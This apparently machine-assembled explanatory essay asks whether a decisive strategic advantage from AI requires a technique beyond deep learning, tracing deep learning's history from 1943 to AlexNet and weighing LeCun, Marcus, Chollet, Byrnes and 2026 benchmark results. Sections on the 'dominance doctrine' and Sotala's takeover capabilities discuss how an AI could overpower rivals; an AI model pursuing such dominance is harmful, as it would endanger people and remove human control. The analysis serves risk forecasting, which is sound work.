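# Does a decisive AI advantage need a technique beyond deep learning, and how long would one take to work?

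## The objection and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its basic ideas date from between the 1950s and the 1980s, but it overtook rival methods only around 2012, after computers had become vastly faster. Some forecasters expect that within a few years AI will be powerful enough to let one state, company or AI system overpower all the others. A common objection is that today's methods will not get that far, and that AI will first need a technique as new as deep learning once was, which will also take decades to work.

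The reply combines a claim about technology with a claim about time, and a handful of terms help to keep the two apart.

### Neural networks, transformers and compute

A neural network is a mathematical structure made of layers of small calculating units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) explains this with a network that tells whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 brightness values, one for each neuron in the bottom layer. Those neurons pass numbers up through a few layers of several thousand neurons each to a top layer of two neurons, which stand for "hot dog" and "not hot dog".

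Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the first answers are worthless. For each labelled picture, the training program measures how far the two output numbers are from the right ones, then works back through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over millions of pictures. This procedure is called backpropagation, and deep learning means using it to train networks of many layers. Nobody writes a rule for what a hot dog looks like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

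The transformer is a network design from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism picks out which parts of the input matter most, such as the words that decide a sentence's meaning. A transformer is still a deep neural network, and developers train it by backpropagation. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, today nearly always a transformer, that developers train to predict text. The training text runs to a trillion or more tokens (words or pieces of words). *Cutting Through the Confusion and Hype* (2024) estimates that a trillion tokens equal about 4 million books. Developers then usually train the model further, on people's judgements of its answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely.

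Here, "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a system. Some writers use the word instead for the chips, their speed, or the whole stock of machines and software. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the compute used to train a leading model at roughly 10 billion times the 2010 level. Most of this calculation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens.

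### Decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his definition, as quoted in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), an AI has this advantage once its technology and other strengths are great enough for "complete world domination". A decisive advantage, for short, is a lead in technology and other means large enough for one actor, whether an AI, a state or a company, to overcome all its rivals together, even if it never does so.

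Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage depends on what rivals have. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. By the same reasoning, a weapon that every state owns gives none of them a decisive advantage. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Sotala defines a much weaker "major strategic advantage" as enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths. An AI system could reach that lower level well before anyone holds a decisive advantage, so the objection would offer no reassurance about catastrophic risk even if every premise were true.

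*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superhuman AI will gain a decisive advantage. Its proponents expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and they expect the leader to turn this into military technology that neutralises all opponents cheaply. Some forecast superhuman AI as early as 2026 to 2029. Proponents of the rival "replacement doctrine" think AI will take over much human work but will not let one actor prevail over everyone else. The objection is compatible with either doctrine, since a person who raises it can accept the whole mechanism of the dominance doctrine and dispute only the date.

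### The objection as four premises

In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. The core ideas of deep learning are decades old.
2. Faster hardware is mainly what made them work.
3. A decisive advantage from AI needs a further fundamental technique.
4. That technique will take as long as deep learning did.

Therefore a decisive advantage from AI, and the danger that comes with it, is decades away.

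The case for the first two premises rests on the history of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train a network of many layers. The psychologist Jon Cohen told MIT Technology Review that this technique is "what all of deep learning is based on". According to the magazine, 26 years passed before increasing computational power "made good on the discovery", in a 2012 paper on image recognition. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, had warned in his first paper that larger networks would soon overburden a conventional computer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning’s Diminishing Returns*. The article says that the number of computations a computer could do in a second then grew roughly 10-million-fold before researchers returned to the approach in the late 2000s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial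 Intelligence* (2024) attributes the start of the deep learning era to the first use of GPUs for training. The winning network of 2012 needed only two GPUs, both made for computer games, according to *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026).

Critics of large language models (LLMs), such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, supply the best-known arguments for the third premise. The fourth extends the history to the next case. In 2017, before anyone had built an LLM on the transformer, MIT Technology Review suggested that deep learning might be nearer the end of a revolution than its beginning, and that the next big thing might then look as backpropagation did in the 1980s, with "smart people plugging away on ideas that don't really work yet". People now make the same case about LLMs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises their argument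 that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at almost all mental tasks), that a new paradigm is necessary, and that AGI is therefore too far off to worry about. The essay accepts the premise about LLMs for the sake of argument, but disputes that needing a new paradigm makes AGI too distant to worry about.

The argument has force because researchers can publish and understand a good idea and still be unable to use it. Researchers in 1986, however clever, could not have built the computers of 2012. If the next important technique is known but not yet usable, or if nobody has thought of it yet, the rapid progress of LLMs gives little information about when it will arrive.

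### Four stages, and the time between them

A claim that a technology "took decades" needs a starting point and an end point. A technology passes through four stages: the idea (someone first publishes it), the demonstration (someone first shows it working well), operation (someone first puts it to practical use) and diffusion (many people use it).

Speech recognition on mobile phones went through idea, demonstration, operation and diffusion. The idea of training a network of many layers by backpropagation was available from 1986. The demonstration came in 2009, when a Microsoft group that had consulted Hinton built prototypes that improved accuracy by more than 30%. Parloff (2016), in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, reports that Microsoft put the technology into its commercial speech products in 2011 and that Google followed in August 2012. By 2016, talking to a phone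 had become ordinary. It took 23 years to get from idea to demonstration, two more to reach operation, and perhaps another five to reach diffusion.

For a technique that does not yet exist, there is also the time before anyone has the idea. The total time from today until the first practical use is then

T = W + L₁ + L₂

where W is the wait for the idea, L₁ the lag from idea to demonstration and L₂ the lag from demonstration to operation. Whether a further term for diffusion belongs in the sum depends on whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage from being first, or needs the technology in wide use throughout its economy and armed forces.

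Deep learning's history gives several possible values for the number extrapolated in premise 4. The dates in the table come from Parloff and MIT Technology Review.

| From | To | Years | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's network, 1958 | Image-recognition result, 2012 | 54 | First network to general demonstration |
| Rosenblatt's network, 1958 | Backpropagation paper, 1986 | 28 | Wait for a missing idea |
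| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | Image-recognition result, 2012 | 26 | Idea to general demonstration |
| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | Bank machines that read handwritten cheques, 1990s | 4 to 13 | Idea to operation, in one narrow task |
| Speech prototypes, 2009 | Microsoft's speech products, 2011 | 2 | Demonstration to operation |

The longest figure combines two kinds of delay. For the first 28 years, the field had no widely known way to train networks of more than two layers, and faster computers alone would not have provided one. Hardware could have been the main thing missing only in the 26 years after that. But banks were widely using neural networks to read cheques at a time when, on the usual account, the technique still lacked the hardware it needed.

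The predicted date depends heavily on which interval is used. If someone publishes the decisive idea in 2026, so that W is zero, a lag of 26 years puts its demonstration in 2052, and a lag of 54 years puts it in 2080. For a smaller step than deep learning, Astral Codex Ten counts five years from the transformer's invention to ChatGPT, the first commercial success built on it. A five-year lag would give 2031. If the idea takes longer to appear, all three dates move later by the same amount.

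### What each premise requires

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a core idea. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs begins with the neural networks of the 1950s but includes the transformer (2017), training on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024), in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The premise holds only if the recent entries are refinements of an old invention. If today's abilities depend on them as much as on backpropagation, then some of current AI's core ideas are very new.

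Premise 2 implies that if researchers in 1986 had owned the machines of 2012, deep learning would have taken off soon afterwards. One difficulty is data. According to Parloff, deep learning still lacked labelled images after computing power had grown, until the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li assembled a free database of more than 14 million pictures, which went online in 2009. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names data, algorithms and compute as the three key technical inputs to AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites retrospective work suggesting that algorithms, data and training methods matter independently of hardware. The premise allows for such contributions because it contains the word "mainly", but it fails if hardware was only one of several similarly important obstacles.

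Premise 3 is true only if neither larger LLMs nor LLMs with ordinary improvements are enough for a decisive advantage. This is a stronger claim than saying that LLMs will never become AGI. Sotala argues that a system could be worse than people at many things and still have the capabilities a takeover requires, and he gives cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation as possible examples. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to rule out a decisive advantage from systems with uneven abilities as well as from general ones.

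The argument is valid only if the missing step is the same size in premises 3 and 4. A new fundamental technique must differ from today's LLMs at least as much as the transformer differed from earlier designs, but it could still be a form of deep learning. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from within deep learning, though not from LLMs. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Showing that AI needs another advance on the scale of the transformer is not enough to show that the delay would be as long as it was for deep learning as a whole.

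Premise 4 depends most heavily on the historical record, which for this purpose is a single case. It holds only if deep learning is a fair guide to other techniques. If premise 2 is right that a shortage of computing power held deep learning back, the next technique must also need far more computing power than exists when it appears, or face another obstacle that takes as long to remove. The delay must also be counted from now. If the crucial idea is already in print, as MIT Technology Review's comparison with the 1980s allows, then W is zero and part of L₁ has already passed.

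The conclusion rests on premises 3 and 4 together. The first two premises describe the past and support the conclusion only as evidence for premise 4. If premise 3 is false, existing methods are enough, so the time a new technique would take does not affect the date. If premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false, the world must wait for a new technique, but the wait could be short. For example, a person who gives premise 3 a probability of 70%, and premise 4 a probability of 60% if premise 3 is true, should give the two together 42%. The danger might still be decades away for some other reason, such as slow progress with LLMs themselves, but that would need a separate argument.

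## Whether deep learning needs a successor

Premise 3 of the objection is that a decisive advantage from AI needs a further fundamental technique. Many AI researchers similarly say that LLMs are not enough, but they mean different things by it. Some want an addition to LLMs, such as a way for a model to keep learning after its release. Others want a different design that would still be a form of deep learning. A few expect the answer to come from outside deep learning. The objection needs a step large enough to delay a decisive advantage by decades, but the steps these researchers propose differ greatly in size.

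### How far back the next branch begins

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treats his list of the landmark inventions behind LLMs as an evolutionary tree that branches at each invention. Two of today's chatbots share a very recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and a 2012 face-recognition system diverged much earlier. He then asks which common ancestor LLMs will share with AGI.

| What AI is said to need | Example | Latest ancestor shared with today's LLMs |
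|---|---|---|
| An addition to LLMs | Learning that continues after release | The LLM itself |
| A new design within deep learning | A network that learns to predict events in video, in outline | Modern deep learning, about 2010 |
| A method outside deep learning | A learning rule taken from the brain that does without backpropagation | Neural networks, 1950s, or none |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on computer hardware. As he reads them, LeCun and Marcus think the field went wrong at the transformer, but neither wants to discard everything before it. If he is right, most of the well-known critics want an addition to deep learning or a new design within it.

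In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything*, Geoffrey Hinton said he thought deep learning would be enough to match all of human intelligence, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". His example of such a breakthrough was the transformer, then three years old. He also wanted far larger networks. GPT-3, the leading LLM at the time, had 175 billion weights, compared with roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Hinton's view supports premise 3 but not premise 4.

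### What text prediction may leave out

Yann LeCun developed the convolutional network, the design behind much of modern computer vision. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he spent 12 years at Meta before leaving to found AMI Labs, for which he raised a reported $1 billion. He makes his fullest technical case against LLMs in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika.

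LeCun's argument starts from a difference between text and the physical world. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. But a video has so many possible next frames that, he says, nobody can calculate a useful probability distribution over them. Developers have tried to get around this by cutting frames into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun thinks this works poorly because much of what the next frame will show isn't contained in the earlier ones.

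LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has two parts trained together. An encoder turns the input into a shorter description that leaves out unpredictable details. A predictor then forecasts the description of what comes next, without generating the picture itself. LeCun compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without the positions of its molecules. JEPA's characteristic failure is that the encoder gives every input the same description, which makes prediction trivial, and the network learns nothing. Training must therefore also favour descriptions that keep as much information about the input as possible.

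LeCun hopes to use such descriptions to build a "world model", a system that takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with a world model could test sequences of actions internally and choose one that reaches its goal. A pure LLM produces one token after another without searching. LeCun grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that an agent unable to predict the consequences of its actions might be dangerous.

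His remaining complaint is that filling gaps by hand is expensive. Developers pay experts to write good answers and train the model on them, but there is no end to the questions people might ask. A model that seems brilliant on common questions can therefore fail at a basic one that is worded unusually.

LeCun also argues from quantities of data, in an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* summarises. At three bytes a token, 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, come to between 60 and 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

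16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has thus received as much raw data through the eyes as an LLM receives from the internet's text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The arithmetic is sound, but the inference is weaker because neighbouring frames of video are nearly identical, so a byte of video usually carries much less new information than a byte of text. People blind from birth also receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason, plan and do science. Finally, the conclusion applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers already train leading models on images too.

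His evidence from driving is harder to dismiss. He pointed out in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions or a robot that does new tasks without training. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports that he thinks LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences.

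Even if LeCun is right on every point, the step he describes is moderate. JEPA is a neural network trained by deep learning, and V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta released in 2025, is built from transformers. JEPA mainly changes what the network learns to predict. The idea is already published, so on LeCun's account the field no longer has to wait for it, although he says that AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

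### Symbols, and learning from few examples

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine deep learning with symbolic methods. A symbolic program stores explicit statements and applies fixed rules to them, as in algebra, so a rule that holds for every x works even for an x the program was never given before. Marcus doubts that a neural network, which has only its weights, can produce reliable reasoning about cases very different from its training examples.

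Marcus's reply to Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%. It put the probability that symbols must be a component of AI at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. Part of Marcus's evidence, which he said was not proof, came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, in which larger models improved on many tasks but not on others.

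Whether Marcus's prediction has come true depends largely on what he counts as a shift. He would include a system that uses an LLM as just one component, alongside a memory for writing and reading symbolic statements. He also imagined a first AGI that was half LLM and half something like Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts and rules, and noted that both camps could then claim victory. Developers have since connected LLMs to program interpreters, databases and proof checkers, all of which apply fixed rules to symbols. If these connections count, Marcus was right that LLMs alone would fall short, and developers supplied part of what was missing within about four years. If they do not count, because the LLM still does most of the reasoning, his prediction remains open. Neither reading implies a delay of decades that would support premise 4.

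Marcus also said he would post a video admitting his error if GPT-10 were simply a larger GPT-3 and could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Developers have since changed the training methods as well as the size, so a newer model that passed this test would not show that size alone was enough.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to the way people measure progress in AI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Under this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can increase skill by adding training data. For example, a chess program that has played millions of games may beat every human but be unable to play draughts.

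Each of the original ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet prefers to search for a short computer program that reproduces the examples, using a neural network to guide the search. This resembles Marcus's proposal, since it combines a program made of symbols with deep learning. Both men's systems would have two parents on Alexander's tree, one of them deep learning.

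### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the largest change is needed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, that LLMs lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it. To meet his standard for AGI, an AI would have to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion of revenue a year, all without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people have, but he expects that LLMs never will.

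Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. He describes it as a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain must fit into the rather small human genome, and evolution had little time to add much after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design as those who lived on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let somebody build a simulation with the cortex's abilities, and nobody has built one.

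Byrnes argues that a much better method could exist even though companies spending billions have not found it. He concedes that profitable technologies are usually discovered soon after they become possible, but he gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell cause from correlation, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

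The argument from the cortex shows that a different and powerful learning algorithm is possible, but not that LLMs will never reach the same abilities. Byrnes needs a separate reason for that second claim, which he states firmly in this essay but declines to argue for. He adds that the world will probably find out quite soon.

His algorithm could fall outside deep learning, since nobody has established that the cortex learns by anything like backpropagation, so his view fits premise 3 better than any other critic's. But he rejects the objection's conclusion because he expects the new method to need little computing power and little further research once somebody finds it. He expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years".

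### The case for scaling, and the positions in between

People who expect LLMs to suffice usually count on additional training as well as scale. They argue that a mixture of the two, including training on human feedback or in chain of thought, has so far overcome each apparent limit. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on anything else while more computing power still produces better LLMs. If progress stalled, he expects them to spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have.

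Some of this disagreement is over what counts as an LLM. LeCun says that a system which generates many answers and selects among them is no longer a pure LLM, but a believer in LLMs can agree with him about how the system works and what it achieves and still call it one. They also disagree about how far the method extends. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, a computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so a model can practise on such tasks without a person marking each attempt. For most other tasks, somebody has to judge the answer. Advocates of scaling must therefore hope that skills learned on easily checked tasks will carry over to the rest, or that developers will find easy ways to check those too.

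Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks current systems have serious gaps but expects developers to close them quickly. He defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. In October 2026 he gave two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to a profile in Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

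Hassabis works for a company that sells AI, and Tom's Guide reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. He still sets a high standard, asking whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905 (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026).

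Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, gives research a larger role. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people do, so a model can excel on tests and then repeat a simple mistake in ordinary use. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Soon afterwards he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

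These dates matter for the objection because they come from people who accept that something is missing. LeCun is the most cautious. He said in October 2025 that LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. In a lecture Brown University reported six months later, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, and that the problem was almost certainly harder than they thought. LeCun's view leaves room for a long wait, Hassabis's leaves almost none, and only the upper part of Sutskever's and Byrnes's ranges comes close to the decades premise 4 requires.

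### What AI researchers said in 2025

People who say such doubts are common usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), a scientific society. AAAI published it in March 2025 with its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to a summary by Teun van der Weij. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered called success unlikely or very unlikely. About 60% thought that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

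The 76% may be a share of a smaller group than the full survey sample. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 36%, or about 171 people, chose the theme covered in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share chose the AGI theme, the 76% would represent about 130 people.

The question on scaling also provides little of the evidence the objection needs. "Current AI approaches" could mean larger models alone or all the training methods in use in early 2025. A researcher who thought LLMs lacked only a better memory could therefore have given the same answer as one who wanted to abandon neural networks. The question also didn't cover how long the missing piece would take, or whether AI short of AGI could give anyone a decisive advantage. However, the result on symbolic methods suggests that many respondents had a large change in mind, closer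 to Marcus's view than to LeCun's.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a continuous path to superhuman AI. His estimate is one critic's impression of his own field and much weaker evidence than a survey, but it suggests that the AAAI's figure depends on whom it asked. The AAAI survey is also older than the most striking test results.

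### What the results of 2026 do to the argument

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the coloured grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at release was 0.50%, according to corrected figures that the foundation published in April in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model, stores the model's notes and carries out its moves.

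AI scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the test saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot account for such a large rise.

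These results count most against the claim that LLMs cannot cope with unfamiliar problems. Chollet's foundation designed the games to be new to the player, and the best score rose from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in six months. If GPT-6 Astra is an LLM with additions, as its predecessors were, this progress did not require an advance as large as the transformer. The results are weaker evidence against Chollet's definition of intelligence than against the prediction many people drew from it, because a score does not show how much training on similar games produced it. FrontierMath is little evidence against LeCun's view, because he expects LLMs to do well at mathematics. His claims about robots and cars still stand, and it is too early to judge his forecast that LLMs will be obsolete by 2030.

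High test scores do not establish that a system is reliable. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any uncorrected error ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a system completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. A short test cannot reliably distinguish between such rates. Even a perfect score on 43 problems would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The formula is too pessimistic for a system that notices and repairs its own mistakes, so this ability may matter more than the raw error rate.

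Continual learning is a separate matter. Developers normally fix an LLM's weights before release, so during a game the model can use what it has discovered only while that information remains in the text it is working from or in notes that the harness keeps. GPT-6 Astra's other score shows the importance of keeping this information available. The foundation measured 99.9% on a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the text. Good notes may therefore be an adequate substitute for continual learning in a short game, but perhaps not in a job that requires building up skill over months.

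Developers could instead collect the experience of a million running copies and train the next model on it. But a model trained on its own conclusions may also learn its own errors and become more confident in them. Experiments, proof checkers and human reviewers can filter out some of those errors, which again favours fields where checking is easy. Nobody yet knows whether this approach will work as well as human learning, but it would add to LLMs without replacing deep learning.

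Long projects, such as founding a company or getting from the physics of 1901 to that of 1905, also require a person or machine to decide which question is worth asking and to persist for months or years before learning whether the choice was right. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath measures this ability. A FrontierMath problem, for example, comes with a clear question and an answer that someone can check. This gap may matter less for premise 3 than for AGI, however. Byrnes's test forbids any human help, but a state or company seeking a decisive advantage has people who can choose the goals, divide up the work and correct the results. The objection would hold only if LLMs remained insufficient even with those people in charge.

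## How long AI ideas have taken to reach working use

Premise 4 assumes that the next fundamental technique will take as long as deep learning did to reach working use. Deep learning combines several inventions made between 1943 and 2012. Some of the inventors had no computer that was fast enough, while others had too few training examples, no workable training procedure, or almost no colleagues who thought neural networks worth pursuing. A new technique might develop much faster on today's machines if slow hardware caused most of the delay, but better hardware would remove only part of the delay if the other shortages mattered as much.

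### From the artificial neuron to backpropagation

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neuron. Their neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. They showed that networks of these neurons could carry out the basic operations of logic, but they had no way for a network to learn, so a person had to choose every connection. They also had no electronic computer to run the networks on.

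In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network with a learning rule. After each error, the rule adjusted the network's weights slightly to bring its output closer to the right answer. The rule worked for only one layer of adjustable weights, and networks with only one such layer cannot do some simple tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single neuron has weights a and b on its two inputs and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. It must switch on when either input is on alone, so a > t and b > t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so the neuron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

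Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, they also objected that computers lacked the processing power for large neural networks. They were right on both points, but solving the two-input problem takes only two extra neurons in a middle layer, so processing power was not the obstacle. The difficulty was training that layer. Rosenblatt's neurons were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually left the output unchanged and didn't show which way to adjust the weight.

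Backpropagation solves this with neurons whose output varies smoothly, so every small change in a weight measurably changes the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and described its use on neural networks in 1982. Most researchers noticed it only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that middle layers trained this way learn useful features.

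It is hard to blame hardware for all of those 16 years. A network that Yann LeCun trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits shows how little computing a useful system could need. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the method of calculation: count the operations for one example, multiply by three because working back through the network costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and multiply by the number of examples processed. LeCun's network made about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every image, and its training processed 167,693 images, counting repeats:

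64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

The Cray-1S, a supercomputer of the late 1970s, performed 110 million operations a second on a standard set of equations (Dongarra, 1993, *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*). At that speed it would have finished LeCun's training in ten minutes. The network was too small to use the Cray efficiently, but even at a hundredth of that speed, training would have taken 16 hours. A machine that could train LeCun's digit reader therefore existed about ten years before he built the reader. In the 1970s very few people knew the training method, and hardly anyone would have used a supercomputer for neural networks.

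### Convolution, memory and graphics chips

LeCun's digit reader was a convolutional network, which applies the same small patch of weights at every position in the picture. Once the network learns to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights. The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network with a similar structure around 1980, but did not train it by backpropagation. LeCun, then at Bell Labs, used backpropagation to train such a network.

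Within a decade, the idea was in commercial use. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) described a system that read several million bank cheques a day. Cheque digits are small, black and white, and of only ten kinds. Recognising thousands of kinds of object in colour photographs takes much larger networks and many more labelled examples, and researchers in the 1990s had neither. Even for digits, engineers working on these readers soon ran short of training examples.

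Networks that process sequences, such as sentences, had a different problem. Training them means sending the error signal back through every word, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, only about 0.0014% of the signal (0.8⁵⁰) is left after 50 words, too little for the network to learn from the start of the sentence. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network with memory cells that carry information forward by addition, so the error signal can travel back with little loss. LSTM networks won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, and Google used them for translation from 2016.

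During the 1990s and 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to train than neural networks and had a firmer mathematical basis. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues revived interest in deep networks with a procedure that trained them one layer at a time. Researchers later found that this procedure was usually unnecessary if they used better starting weights, a simpler type of neuron and enough data. Those improvements would have run on older computers, but few people had been looking for them.

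Graphics chips made training much faster, because they perform many simple calculations at once. They suited neural networks by luck, of a kind that the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery". In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software for running general programs on its graphics chips. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported training some networks up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Even so, few researchers used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012, according to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018).

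They changed their minds because of AlexNet, the convolutional network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its inventors gave hardware much of the credit. In a passage that PhyseaWiki quotes, they wrote that using convolutional networks on large numbers of detailed pictures had been "prohibitively expensive", but that graphics chips had become powerful enough to train large networks.

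Besides faster chips, AlexNet needed many labelled pictures and ways to keep the network from memorising them. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* explains that a network with 60 million weights quickly memorises a collection of some 10,000 pictures and then does badly on new ones. The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and AlexNet's inventors made up to 2,048 versions of each by cropping and mirroring it. They also used dropout, a new technique that switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Google put a similar network into its photo search in 2013, a year after the contest.

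### AlexNet on the computers of the 1990s

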